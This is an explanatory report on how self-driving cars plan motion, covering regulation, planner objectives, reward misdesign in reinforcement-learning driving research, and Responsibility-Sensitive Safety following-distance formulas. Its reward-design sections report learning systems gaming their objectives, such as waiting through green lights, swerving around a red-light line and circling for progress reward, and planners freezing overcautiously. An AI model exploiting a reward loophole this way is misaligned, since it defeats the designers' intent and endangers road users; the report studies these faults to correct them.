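# Autonomous driving: safe driving rules and human preferences for comfort, smoothness and social behaviour

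## How a self-driving car chooses its motion

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer does some or all of the driving, using data from sensors. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, uses the term "dynamic driving task" for everything a driver does in real time: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling or sounding the horn. The term excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destination.

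The planner is the part of the system that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. In almost any traffic scene, many paths would avoid a collision, but not all of them would be good driving, so the planner needs a way to rank them.

### From sensors to steering

Suppose a car is travelling at 13 metres per second, about 47 kilometres an hour, on a street with one lane each way. Forty metres ahead, a cyclist is riding in the same direction at 5 metres per second, and another car is coming the other way. The gap shrinks by 8 metres every second, so the car will reach the cyclist in 5 seconds. Engineers call this the time to collision.

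In the classical sequence for handling such a scene, sensors collect data and software then carries out perception, prediction, planning and control (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*).

Perception turns raw sensor readings into a description of the street, such as where a cyclist is and how fast they are moving, where other cars are parked or approaching, and how much of the road is free. Waymo, which runs robotaxis (cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver responsible for the driving), uses three kinds of sensor. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, radar tracks speeds through rain, fog and dust, and lidar measures the geometry of the scene. Waymo's account of its newest sensors (2026) explains that lidar scans with its own laser beams,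 so it can build a three-dimensional picture of a street and the cyclists in it without relying on reflected daylight or street lamps.

Prediction means forecasting where other road users will be over the next several seconds. The cyclist will probably ride straight on but may swing out around a parked car. A planner can instead react only to what the sensors detect now. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 works on robot motion, reports that within one large family of planners, the reactive ones lack foresight, while those that forecast can become overly conservative when the forecast is uncertain. Forecasting is harder still because people respond to the car. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023) criticises traditional designs for often treating road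 users as moving obstacles, although people keep adapting to the situation. For example, the oncoming driver may slow down if the car pulls out to pass, but has no reason to if it hangs back.

Crosato and colleagues divide the next step, planning, into two tasks. Decision-making picks the manoeuvre, such as passing the cyclist now or following and passing later. Path-planning works out the exact line and speed. If the car must gain 32 metres on the cyclist to pull out, get clear and return to its lane, the pass takes four seconds at a speed difference of 8 metres per second. In that time the car covers 52 metres, and so does an oncoming car at the same speed. If the two cars were 130 metres apart at the start, they are 26 metres apart at the end, which is one second at their combined speed. The cars do not collide, but geometry alone cannot determine whether one second is an acceptable margin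 for the cyclist, the oncoming driver or the passenger.

Control turns the chosen path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amends the approval rules, makes a similar legal distinction. A "tactical function" includes deciding whether to overtake, when to begin and at what speed. An "operational function" makes the small changes in steering and braking that keep the car in its lane and maintain its distance. The sequence repeats constantly, so the planner can produce a new path if the cyclist wobbles halfway through the pass.

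### Constraints and weighted terms

Designers can build a requirement or preference into a planner either as a constraint or as a weighted term. A constraint is a condition that the chosen path must satisfy, however well it scores otherwise. A weighted term is one part of the objective, the score the planner uses to rank possible paths, and good results on other terms can outweigh a bad result on that one.

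Some invented figures show how much hangs on the choice. Suppose the designers would like 1.5 metres between the car and the cyclist. One path squeezes past at 0.6 metres with no delay. Another waits behind the cyclist for six seconds and then passes with the full 1.5 metres. Let the planner minimise

cost = delay in seconds + *k* × metres of clearance missing,

where *k* is the weight on clearance. The squeeze costs 0.9*k* and the wait costs 6. With *k* at 4, the squeeze wins by 3.6 to 6. With *k* at 10, the wait wins by 6 to 9. But if oncoming traffic stretches the wait to twenty seconds, the squeeze wins again, 9 to 20. Whatever the weight, some delay is long enough to buy the missing clearance.

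If the designers make the 1.5 metres a constraint instead, squeezing past the cyclist is ruled out, whatever the weights and however long the delay. The drawback is that on a street where the car can never get more than 1.4 metres of clearance, it follows the cyclist to the end.

A planner can combine both methods. Shen and colleagues describe one, for robots moving among people, that first keeps only low-risk positions and then picks the path with the lowest sum of collision probability, distance to the goal and risk of entering a dense crowd. Another planner in their survey keeps a set of paths with different trade-offs between, for example, risk, time and energy, instead of fixing the weights in advance. It drops any path that another path beats on every measure. Someone must still choose a path from the set or write a rule for choosing one.

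In Waymo's cars, a separate onboard layer acts as a constraint on the driving software. It checks every path the software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo handles comfort differently, through a learned model it calls the Critic, which grades driving on the road and in simulation for safety, legality, smoothness in turns and comfortable braking. Waymo uses such grades to train the driving software, so a jolt counts against a drive without ruling it out. Waymo's account omits the limits themselves and the weight given to comfortable braking against progress, so an outsider can't judge the balance from it.

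Regulators also set constraints and allow exceptions to them. For driverless vehicles with standing or unrestrained occupants, the European Commission limits combined horizontal acceleration to 2.4 metres per second squared where no specific traffic rule applies. A car braking at that rate from 13 metres per second needs about 35 metres to stop. The Commission also limits jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to 5 metres per second cubed. Passengers feel jerk as a jolt. The same clause allows a vehicle to exceed both limits in an emergency. The Commission sets no such limits for belted passengers in ordinary cars.

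### Hand-written parts and end-to-end training

In the classical design, engineers write much of this by hand. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that engineers can spend years adding rules for rare situations that human drivers handle intuitively. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces a second difficulty to the interfaces between separate modules. Engineers may tune a perception module for a detection score that has little to do with good planning, and a prediction module may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use. In the street scene, half-metre errors in the positions of a distant parked van and the cyclist might count equally in a detection score, but the error in the cyclist's position matters far more for planning the pass.

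End-to-end driving is the response to this. Guan and colleagues use the term for a system that developers train as a whole, from sensor input to driving output, with the final action or plan as the target. Early examples turned a camera image directly into a steering angle. Many current systems still contain recognisable parts, such as maps of occupied space or lists of objects, but training adjusts those parts to improve the final driving.

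Tesla took the idea furthest in a mass-market car. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its "Full Self-Driving" software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single neural network. They say such models are usually trained in two phases. In the first, imitation learning, the model learns to copy human drivers, including their lane position, merging, yielding and biases. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model drives through rare and difficult scenes, many of them simulated, and training strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward. The reward can cover safety margins, smoothness and how rarely a human has to step in.

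So an end-to-end system also has an objective, but it is in the training process rather than in the car's program. Someone reading the finished software can no longer look up how much weight the system gives to leaving space for a cyclist.

Waymo uses a design between the two. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but also outputs explicit objects and road layout, which the separate validation layer can check. The company argues that a pure end-to-end network risks failures that nobody can explain. It also does not want to return to hand-picked variables. "There's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer," Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov told the newsletter Understanding AI, in *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

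### Who is responsible for the driving

How to interpret a manoeuvre depends on whether a human is supervising it. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary from an engineers' association, defines six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels during a trip.

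Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. The system may steer and control speed, but according to SAE Update (2022), the association's magazine, the driver "must constantly supervise these support features". A driver who stops watching the road still counts as the driver. Under the UN regulation on driver control assistance, drivers also remain responsible at all times. The supervised form of Tesla's system is in this category, even though it can drive a whole urban trip.

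From Level 3 up, the system performs the complete driving task while it is engaged, and the wording on the SAE (2021) chart changes to "You are not driving". At Level 3 the system may still prompt the human to take over, but at Levels 4 and 5 it will not. Driverless robotaxis operate at Level 4.

The distinction between supervised and driverless cars matters for driving manner as well as for liability. A supervising driver can take control of a car that hesitates behind a cyclist, but a robotaxi passenger cannot, and so has to accept the balance the designers chose between waiting and going. The European Commission requires driverless vehicles to give occupants a way to request a stop, but not a way to make the car go. If the design includes a remote operator, that person may confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary car proposes but may not drive the car.

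### Whose preferences, and whose decision

In this report, safety means the absence of unreasonable risk to people in and around the car. The European Commission calls a risk unreasonable when it exceeds that of a human-driven vehicle in comparable service. Comfort is how the ride feels, physically and mentally, to the people inside. Smoothness is gradual change in the car's speed and direction, which instruments can measure as low acceleration and jerk. Social behaviour is how the car deals with other people on the road, including how it yields, takes its turn and makes its intentions clear.

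Passengers have the most obvious stake because they feel every jolt and delay. Other drivers have to follow the car, merge with it and predict what it will do. Crosato and colleagues warn that cautious but unnecessary stops at intersections might cause rear-end crashes. Pedestrians and cyclists have the most to lose in a collision, and they never agreed to share the street with the car. Residents have to deal with blocked lanes and traffic even if they never ride in one. Regulators answer to all of these groups and must write rules that manufacturers can follow.

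Passengers and pedestrians can want different things when a car slows at a crossing. In studies that Crosato and colleagues review, pedestrians understood sooner that a car was yielding when it braked early and its nose dipped strongly. A car that crept up slowly while yielding was harder to read. Passengers would probably rather avoid the dip. In other studies, however, pedestrians felt comfortable and set off quickly when the car slowed early and braked lightly, and they kept away when it braked harshly. Early braking suits both groups here, but no one braking strength is best for both.

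The rule "do not collide" doesn't determine whether the car should stop gently or firmly, because both stops satisfy it. Choosing between them requires adding something to the rule, and someone has to decide what to add.

Governments have begun to regulate how self-driving cars move. The European Commission requires a driverless vehicle to keep appropriate distances, avoid disrupting traffic, anticipate what others will do so that it changes speed gently, and obey local traffic rules. In an emergency, it may not put the safety of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. They require vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). One of the two texts, UN Regulation 185, is not yet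 in force. On 30 July the UN (2026) notified governments that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months.

A planner can use these qualities only if they are expressed as numbers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft global text, quotes the requirement that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision" and points out that the draft sets no quantitative performance limits. Manufacturers must instead argue, with evidence, that their system is free of unreasonable risk.

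Two British proposals from the spring of 2026 show how much room that leaves. The first concerns the ban on unreasonable disruption of traffic. As GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises it, a car may still join from a slip road or wait at an unprotected turn, even though others then have to adjust their speed. The second, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have the manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the standard of the "competent and careful human driver", and would accept more than one method. On that reading, a government can require careful driving and leave the manufacturer to work out details such as how long to wait behind the cyclist.

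## What an objective built on collisions rewards

The simplest objective for safe driving counts only collisions, scoring minus one for each crash and zero otherwise. A parked car gets the best possible score, since any trip adds some risk of a crash and earns nothing. A planner that maximizes this score will therefore keep the car parked.

Designers therefore have to reward progress as well, and then they have to decide how much progress is worth a crash. Take an objective that gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 50 per crash. On a 10 km trip, arriving scores 10, staying parked scores 0, and crashing halfway scores 5 − 50 = −45. A car that arrives nine times for every two crashes gains 90 points and loses 90. It has driven 100 km in the process, so the objective is indifferent between parking and driving at one crash per 50 km. For any objective of this form,

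kilometres per crash at the point of indifference = penalty per crash ÷ reward per kilometre.

The collision penalty of 50 determines how often a car can crash and still score better than it would by staying parked, though whoever chose the number may never have thought about crash rates. A car that crashes every 60 km, for example, still scores better by driving.

A much larger penalty causes the opposite problem. At 1,000,000 points per crash, a car that crashes once per 500,000 km can expect to lose 20 points on a trip that earns 10, so it never leaves. The same calculation applies during a trip. For a car stopped behind a parked van with 5 km to go, pulling out is worth 5 points. If the planner estimates the risk of a crash at one in 100,000, the expected penalty is 10 points and the car stays behind the van. With the penalty back at 50, it would pull out at any risk below one in eleven.

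Anything the objective omits has a weight of zero. A smooth trip and one that jolts the passengers at every junction both score 10. If the jolting gains even a few metres, the rougher trip scores higher.

### Testing published objectives

Knox, Allievi and colleagues at Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI checked whether real objectives had these faults. Their 2021 paper, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving systems, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. The researchers examined 10 closely and wrote to the authors for missing details, since only one of the ten had described its learning problem in full.

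One of their eight checks compares preference orders. Find two drives that people would rank the same way, and see whether the objective agrees. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the ten objectives allowed the comparison, and seven of the nine scored the crash higher. (One of the seven came from a racing video game, where road-safety standards do not apply.)

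The objective published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for total collision damage. The penalty for wrecking the car therefore equalled the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Knox and colleagues estimate that on a 1 km trip, staying parked scored 0, crashing halfway scored 501 and arriving scored 1,003.

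Penalties for delay can have the same effect. Another of the ten objectives, for driving through a roundabout, deducted 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision. Waiting ten seconds therefore lost the car as many points as a crash. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes how a car facing a stationary obstacle may drive into it because the penalties for a long wait add up to more than the penalty for the collision.

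The two objectives that ranked parking above crashing then faced a check on indifference points. Knox and colleagues looked for the probability of success, *p*, at which a risky trip scores the same on average as staying parked:

score of parking = *p* × score of arriving + (1 − *p*) × score of crashing.

Under an objective designed for crossing intersections, parking scored −1, because the car lost points for time until the attempt ran out. Arriving scored 0.8 and crashing −10.1. Driving therefore scored the same as parking, on average, when the chance of arriving, *p*, was 0.83, or about five successful crossings per crash. A crossing was about 20 metres long, so this was one crash per 0.11 km. Under the other objective, for driving through crowds, driving and parking scored the same at one crash per 1.02 km.

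For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes in that age group by 37, an estimate of the added risk from drunkenness. None of the nine objectives required a lower crash rate than that, and the strictest allowed one 2,000 times as high.

Some of that gap comes from the method. Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and trip lengths for several papers. The two short courses were also harder than average driving, and a simulator counts every contact, while police hear of only some crashes. But these differences probably don't explain a factor of 2,000.

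### Missing attributes and shaped rewards

The check for missing attributes starts from a list of what matters in a drive, such as progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and the effects on people outside. An objective that omits one of these gives it no weight. Knox and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards progress but ignores passengers, which can produce high acceleration and jerk. They treat a failed check as a reason to investigate, rather than proof of a fault. In their later review, Abouelazm and colleagues found nine publications that left out comfort. They also criticised the common flat penalty for collisions, which penalises a low-speed bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

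Designers who include an attribute in the objective still have to choose how to measure it. If they measure progress as the fraction of the route covered, a taxi service that always stops halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would prefer the second service for their own commutes.

There is also no obvious way to weigh progress, comfort and crashes against each other. Knox and colleagues suggest valuing each outcome in money, based on what people would pay for it. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth one dollar, an objective that counted only travel and deaths would rate driving with one death per 11.6 million km as equal to not driving. Expressing the trade-off in money makes it easier to inspect, but someone still has to accept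 it.

Reward shaping adds a term rewarding behaviour that usually leads to good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of the outcomes people want. Designers use it because a learning system may otherwise drive for minutes before it gets any useful signal. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers. Eight of those were among the ten they studied closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the real objective.

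Following the hint can conflict with achieving the goal. One objective penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from someone driving erratically. A system trained for racing stuck to the centre of the track when a faster line was available. In the worst cases, a learning system drives in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly.

In the best-known safe form of shaping, the designer gives every situation a number, called its potential, and rewards the car for the change in potential at each step. If the car returns to an earlier situation, the gains and losses cancel, so driving in circles earns no extra reward. Done correctly, this speeds up learning without changing which way of driving is best.

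Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, found a newer example of unsafe shaping in Roach, a popular CARLA system. Its objective rewarded the car for matching a target speed, which was zero at a red light. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly. In some training runs, the car learned to wait through the green for the next red, when it could easily earn reward by standing still. In most runs the car eventually stopped doing this, but the trained cars still approached green lights more slowly than usual.

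### Whether heavy penalties stop a car from learning

Knox and colleagues consider an objection to their standard, which is that a lenient crash penalty can help a system learn to drive. Early in training, the system crashes constantly. If each crash is penalized as heavily as it should be on a real road, the system may learn to stop moving, which is the correct choice given how badly it drives, and never get the practice it needs.

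They reply that designers can start from a system that already drives reasonably well, or use shaping openly. For example, the collision penalty could start small and grow as the driving improves, until it reaches its true value. They argue that the acceptable crash rate is part of the task and should not depend on how good the learner is.

Later experiments show that simulated cars can end up barely moving, though heavy penalties are only one cause. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 ways of rewarding a simulated car. Under the two that penalised collisions and rewarded nothing, cars averaged about 0.4 km/h and never completed a trip, much as expected from the parked-car argument. But a car rewarded for progress and overtaking averaged only 1.25 km/h and also failed every trip, so a car that barely moves does not by itself prove that the collision penalty was too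 high.

Jaeger and colleagues saw cars stall for another reason. When they trained Roach on larger batches of experience, it stayed still on many routes, and its benchmark score fell from 34 to 2. The shaping rewards, which were meant to help the car learn, kept it from moving because a stationary car still earned them for its position and direction.

### Reward design in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has fixed some of these faults, but its objectives still allow crash rates far too high for a real road. The studies below used simulators, so they do not show what robotaxis on the road optimise.

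Jaeger and colleagues, who cite the Knox review, replaced Roach's many reward terms with a simple objective. The car earns up to 100 points for completing its route. It earns less while it is speeding or giving an uncomfortable ride, and a collision ends the drive and deducts 1 point. They kept this penalty small so that it would not deter an untrained model from driving.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and deducts 0.75 per collision, but lets the car continue after a crash. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and deducts 1 for a collision or leaving the road. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives 0.25 points per waypoint, with waypoints about five seconds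 apart, and deducts more for collisions at higher speeds. At its highest setting, it deducts 2.3 points for a crash at 13 metres per second.

| Objective | Parking | Trip with a crash | Arriving safely | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues | 0 | 49 (halfway) | 100 | None: crashing beats parking |
| *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* | 0 | 0.25 (then arrives) | 1 | None: crashing beats parking |
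| Cornelisse and colleagues | 0 | −1 (trip ends) | 1 | One crash per safe arrival |
| Sisask and colleagues, counting waypoints and collisions only | 0 | −1.3 (halfway, eight waypoints) | 2 | One crash per 46 seconds of driving |

Other objectives have similar proportions. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) deducts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and awards 25 for arriving. Counting only these terms, three arrivals offset five collisions with pedestrians.

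But a lenient objective does not necessarily produce a dangerous driver. Jaeger and colleagues' car had about a seventh as many vehicle collisions as Roach, although it had 30 times as much training experience. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained Gigaflow at Apple by letting copies of it drive among each other for 1.6 billion simulated km. They varied the objective's weights from car to car, so some drove cautiously and others tended to run red lights. In simulation, the trained system averaged more than 3 million km between incidents.

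The two findings are compatible because a car that crashes loses the points for the rest of its trip as well as incurring the penalty. If it can avoid the crash and still arrive, it scores more than if it crashes, however small the penalty. The indifference point matters when safety and progress conflict. Suppose a car under Jaeger and colleagues' objective is halfway along its route, behind an obstacle that will never move. Waiting leaves it with 50 points. Squeezing past brings 100 if it works and 49 if it ends in a crash. Leaving aside the smaller penalties and any discount for delay, squeezing past has the higher expected score unless the chance of crashing is above 98%.

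This may also explain why researchers disagree about how much the weights matter. *Driving is a Game* (2025) reports that changing them had only a minor effect on a standard benchmark, while removing the progress term did the most harm. Sisask and colleagues, who also varied the weights from car to car, found a larger effect at the bottom of the range. Pairs in which both cars had very low collision penalties made up 1% of pairs but 8% of collisions. The effect of the penalty for leaving the road levelled off above a quarter of its maximum. They suggest that unless the penalty is very low, a car has little to gain from hitting the road edge.

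Comfort now gets more attention than it used to, but still unevenly. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) deducts points when acceleration exceeds 3 metres per second squared or jerk exceeds 5 metres per second cubed. Below those thresholds, it penalises a rough ride no more than a smooth one. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards distance, speed, lane position and the outcome of the trip, but not comfort. Jaeger and colleagues include comfort, but they set wide limits and warn that the result might not be comfortable in a real car.

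Some newer designs address waiting directly. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by factors for safety and comfort instead of adding them up, so a stationary car earns no reward for being well positioned. The comfort factor never falls below 0.5, so even a very rough ride loses at most half its reward. *CRAFT* (2026) penalises a car for creeping when it should go and the path is clear.

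Sisask and colleagues modelled each red light as a line across the lane entering the intersection and penalised cars for crossing it. This left a loophole, and some cars swung into the oncoming lane and drove around the line. These cases made up about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others occurred because the training rules and the test's rules differed on when a car has entered the intersection.

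Sisask and colleagues also gave no reward for letting pedestrians cross, and the car stopped for only 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk. A penalty for driving past waiting pedestrians would be easy to add. Rewarding the car for yielding to other cars is harder, because the researchers have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded.

A car can instead learn such behaviour from people. Cornelisse and colleagues warned that their bare objective could teach a car to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. They kept it but added a penalty for departing from a model of human driving. With 30 minutes of human data, the car caused collisions in 0.7% of test scenes with recorded human traffic, down from 2.1%, but it left the road in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%.

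## Safe following distance and worst-case assumptions

Designers can forbid any path on which the car might cause a collision, rather than just penalising collisions. It is harder to decide which possible collisions the rule should cover. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with traffic on all sides, cannot stop other cars from swerving into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that a planner that had to avoid such situations would have to stay in the parking lot.

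The three worked at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is meant to guarantee only that the car will never cause a crash. They took the idea from the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Drivers meet that duty by guarding against some of the things other people might do and ignoring the rest, and RSS uses numbers to define which of those things a car must guard against.

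"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for an alternative to proving safety by mileage. It estimates that human drivers have about one fatal crash per million hours. To show that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer, a company would need to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planning software.

### Five rules and a proof

RSS formalises five common-sense rules:

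1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you the right of way, and do not take it.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

The fifth rule can override ordinary traffic rules. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page gives the example of a car that veers into the next lane to avoid an object that suddenly appears.

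The first rule covers following distance. Time to collision is a poor guide to it. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) gives the example of a car travelling at 10 metres per second, three centimetres behind one travelling at 9.99. The gap closes so slowly that the time to collision is three seconds, and an emergency brake set to act at two seconds would not engage. A sensible driver worries about what would happen if the car in front braked.

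RSS therefore defines the minimum safe gap by a worst case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind takes a moment to respond, speeds up throughout that moment, and then brakes until it stops. The shortest gap that prevents a collision is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

where

- *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* the speed of the car in front;
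- *ρ* is the response time of the car behind;
- *a* is the strongest acceleration it might apply during that time;
- *b* is the least braking it will then apply;
- *B* is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front.

The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers while responding, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

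When the gap is shorter than *d*, the situation is "dangerous" and the car behind must make a "proper response". During the response time, it may do anything within the acceleration limit *a*. After that, it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped and the gap is still too short, it must not set off. The car in front must not brake harder than *B*.

Induction proves that this prevents collisions on a single lane. Suppose the car behind starts at a safe distance. It cannot hit the car in front without first getting too close, so any collision must come after a first moment at which the gap becomes dangerous. Just before that moment, the gap was long enough for the worst case in the formula. If the car then makes the proper response, either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops without a collision and waits until the gap is safe before moving. In both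 cases the car is back at a safe distance, so the same argument applies to every later dangerous moment. The proof holds as long as the car behind brakes as the proper response requires and the car in front neither brakes harder than *B* nor rolls backwards.

With several cars nearby, the planner works out the proper response to each one separately and obeys the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors chose their definitions so that these limits never conflict. For instance, a car doesn't have to speed up for a tailgater, because that could conflict with braking for the car in front.

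*Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) objects that this pairwise scheme makes a car answerable only for its own collisions. If a car keeps braking, the driver behind may brake too, until a third car runs into the second. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated several of the RSS rules into a formal logic of obligation and derived that the rules permit a car to help cause such a crash. The derivation depends on their translation, but the example is plausible without it. Under RSS, a car that brakes needlessly but within the limit *B* does not breach its duty to the driver behind, who has to keep a safe distance.

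### One formula, many gaps

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The car behind responds within 1 second, might accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The car in front might brake at 8 m/s². The car behind can cover 21 metres and reach 22 m/s before it brakes, and then needs another 60.5 metres to stop, or 81.5 metres in total. The car in front stops in 25 metres, so the minimum gap is 56.5 metres.

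| Assumptions at 20 m/s | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 56.5 m |
| The car in front could stop instantly | 81.5 m |
| No acceleration during the response time | 45 m |
| Own braking of 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| Response time of 0.3 s | 34.1 m |
| Response time of 0.3 s and own braking of 6 m/s² | 16.5 m |

Every row uses the same formula, but the longest gap is about five times the shortest because its assumptions are more cautious.

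The two-second gap that many drivers learn to keep is 40 metres at this speed, which is in the middle of the table. The formula gives the same distance, 2 × 20 = 40 metres, for a driver who takes two seconds to react, does not speed up meanwhile, and brakes exactly as hard as the car in front. An RSS car with a quick response and firm brakes may follow much more closely.

A shorter gap means harder braking when something goes wrong. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, interprets *b* as the hardest comfortable braking rather than the hardest the car can manage. If *b* were 8 m/s² for the car in the first row, its gap would shrink from 56.5 to about 26 metres. The extra distance of roughly 30 metres allows a gentler stop. This also helps the driver behind, because someone who follows two seconds back and takes two seconds to react has to brake as hard as the RSS car does.

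Limiting jerk also lengthens the gap. Mobileye's 2018 version, a system meant to help human drivers, lets braking build up gradually, and its formula has no separate response time. At 20 m/s, with braking that builds up to 4 m/s², the formula gives a gap of about 33 metres if jerk is limited to 5 m/s³ and about 62 metres if it is limited to 1 m/s³.

People who tried to implement RSS have had trouble choosing its parameter values. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, written for a software library that runs RSS checks, suggests a conservative starting point: a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 3.5 m/s² during that time, and braking of 4 m/s² for the following car and 8 m/s² for the car in front. With both cars travelling at 20 metres per second, these values give a following distance of almost 66 metres. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², so even these conservative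 values don't cover the physical worst case.

Intel found that allowing for acceleration could by itself double the minimum following distance. At 50 km/h with a two-second response time, assuming that a car might accelerate at about 4 m/s² raises the minimum from 40 to about 80 metres. The usual German rule, half the speed in km/h taken as metres, gives 25 metres. One remedy Intel suggests is to count acceleration only up to the speed limit.

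Assumptions about sideways movement can make a car just as sluggish. Two cars 2 metres wide, each centred in a 3-metre lane, are each half a metre from the line. If each must allow for the other drifting towards it for two seconds before correcting, and the limits on sideways acceleration and braking are equal, both limits must be below 0.1 m/s². A lane change would then take almost 8 seconds. Intel therefore assumes that cars correct a drift four times as hard as they begin one.

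### Room for agile driving

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted the RSS rules to match how people understand reasonable care, to be verifiable by an engineer, and to lead to agile driving. They argued that overly defensive driving would confuse other drivers and block traffic.

RSS lets a car merge into a main road in dense traffic as long as the cars that have priority can stop in time, even if they have to slow down. A stricter rule would let a car change lanes only if everyone else could carry on exactly as before, which the RSS paper calls over-cautious for most societies.

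The paper also notes that the parameters trade soundness against usefulness. A higher *B* covers more of what the car in front might do, so the proof fails in fewer real situations, but the required gap grows. If *B* is infinite, the planner must treat every car ahead as stationary, which prevents normal traffic flow. The paper calls for regulators to set reasonable values, which could differ between robots and humans and between dry roads and ice.

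RSS permits agile driving without requiring it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added a sixth rule to capture Mobileye's point that a car changing lanes need not wait forever for a perfect gap. In their logic the rule is a permission, so a car that waits breaks no rule. Whether the car changes lanes depends on the planner's objective, and RSS alone does not prevent freezing, in which a planner stops because it classifies every way forward as unsafe.

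### Brakes, tyres and ice

The proof requires the true braking values of both cars, which nobody on the road knows exactly. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how this uncertainty affects the guarantee. Intel, where Weast worked, funded the study, which aimed to validate and improve RSS.

The car in front may stop faster than expected because its owner fitted better brakes or tyres. The car behind may stop more slowly because its brakes are hot, wet or worn. A slope changes the braking distance, and on a bend the tyres use some of their grip to turn, which leaves less for braking. Two cars on the same road may also be on different surfaces. In snow, the first car can brake on a cleared wheel track while the second, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

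A designer could assume the worst for all of these at once. Koopman and colleagues calculated the minimum gap between two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second. If the rear car was on ice and the front car on a good surface, the gap had to be more than half a kilometre. Other drivers would hardly tolerate that on a warm summer day, and even a long gap can fail to prevent a collision. In the researchers' example of an icy valley, the leading car slides down one side, up the other and back down into the car behind it.

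The safe-distance formula also has a flaw. Its original proof assumes that the car in front brakes harder than the one behind. The gap is then smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so the formula needs to check only those moments. If the car behind can brake harder, the cars can collide before they stop, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's.

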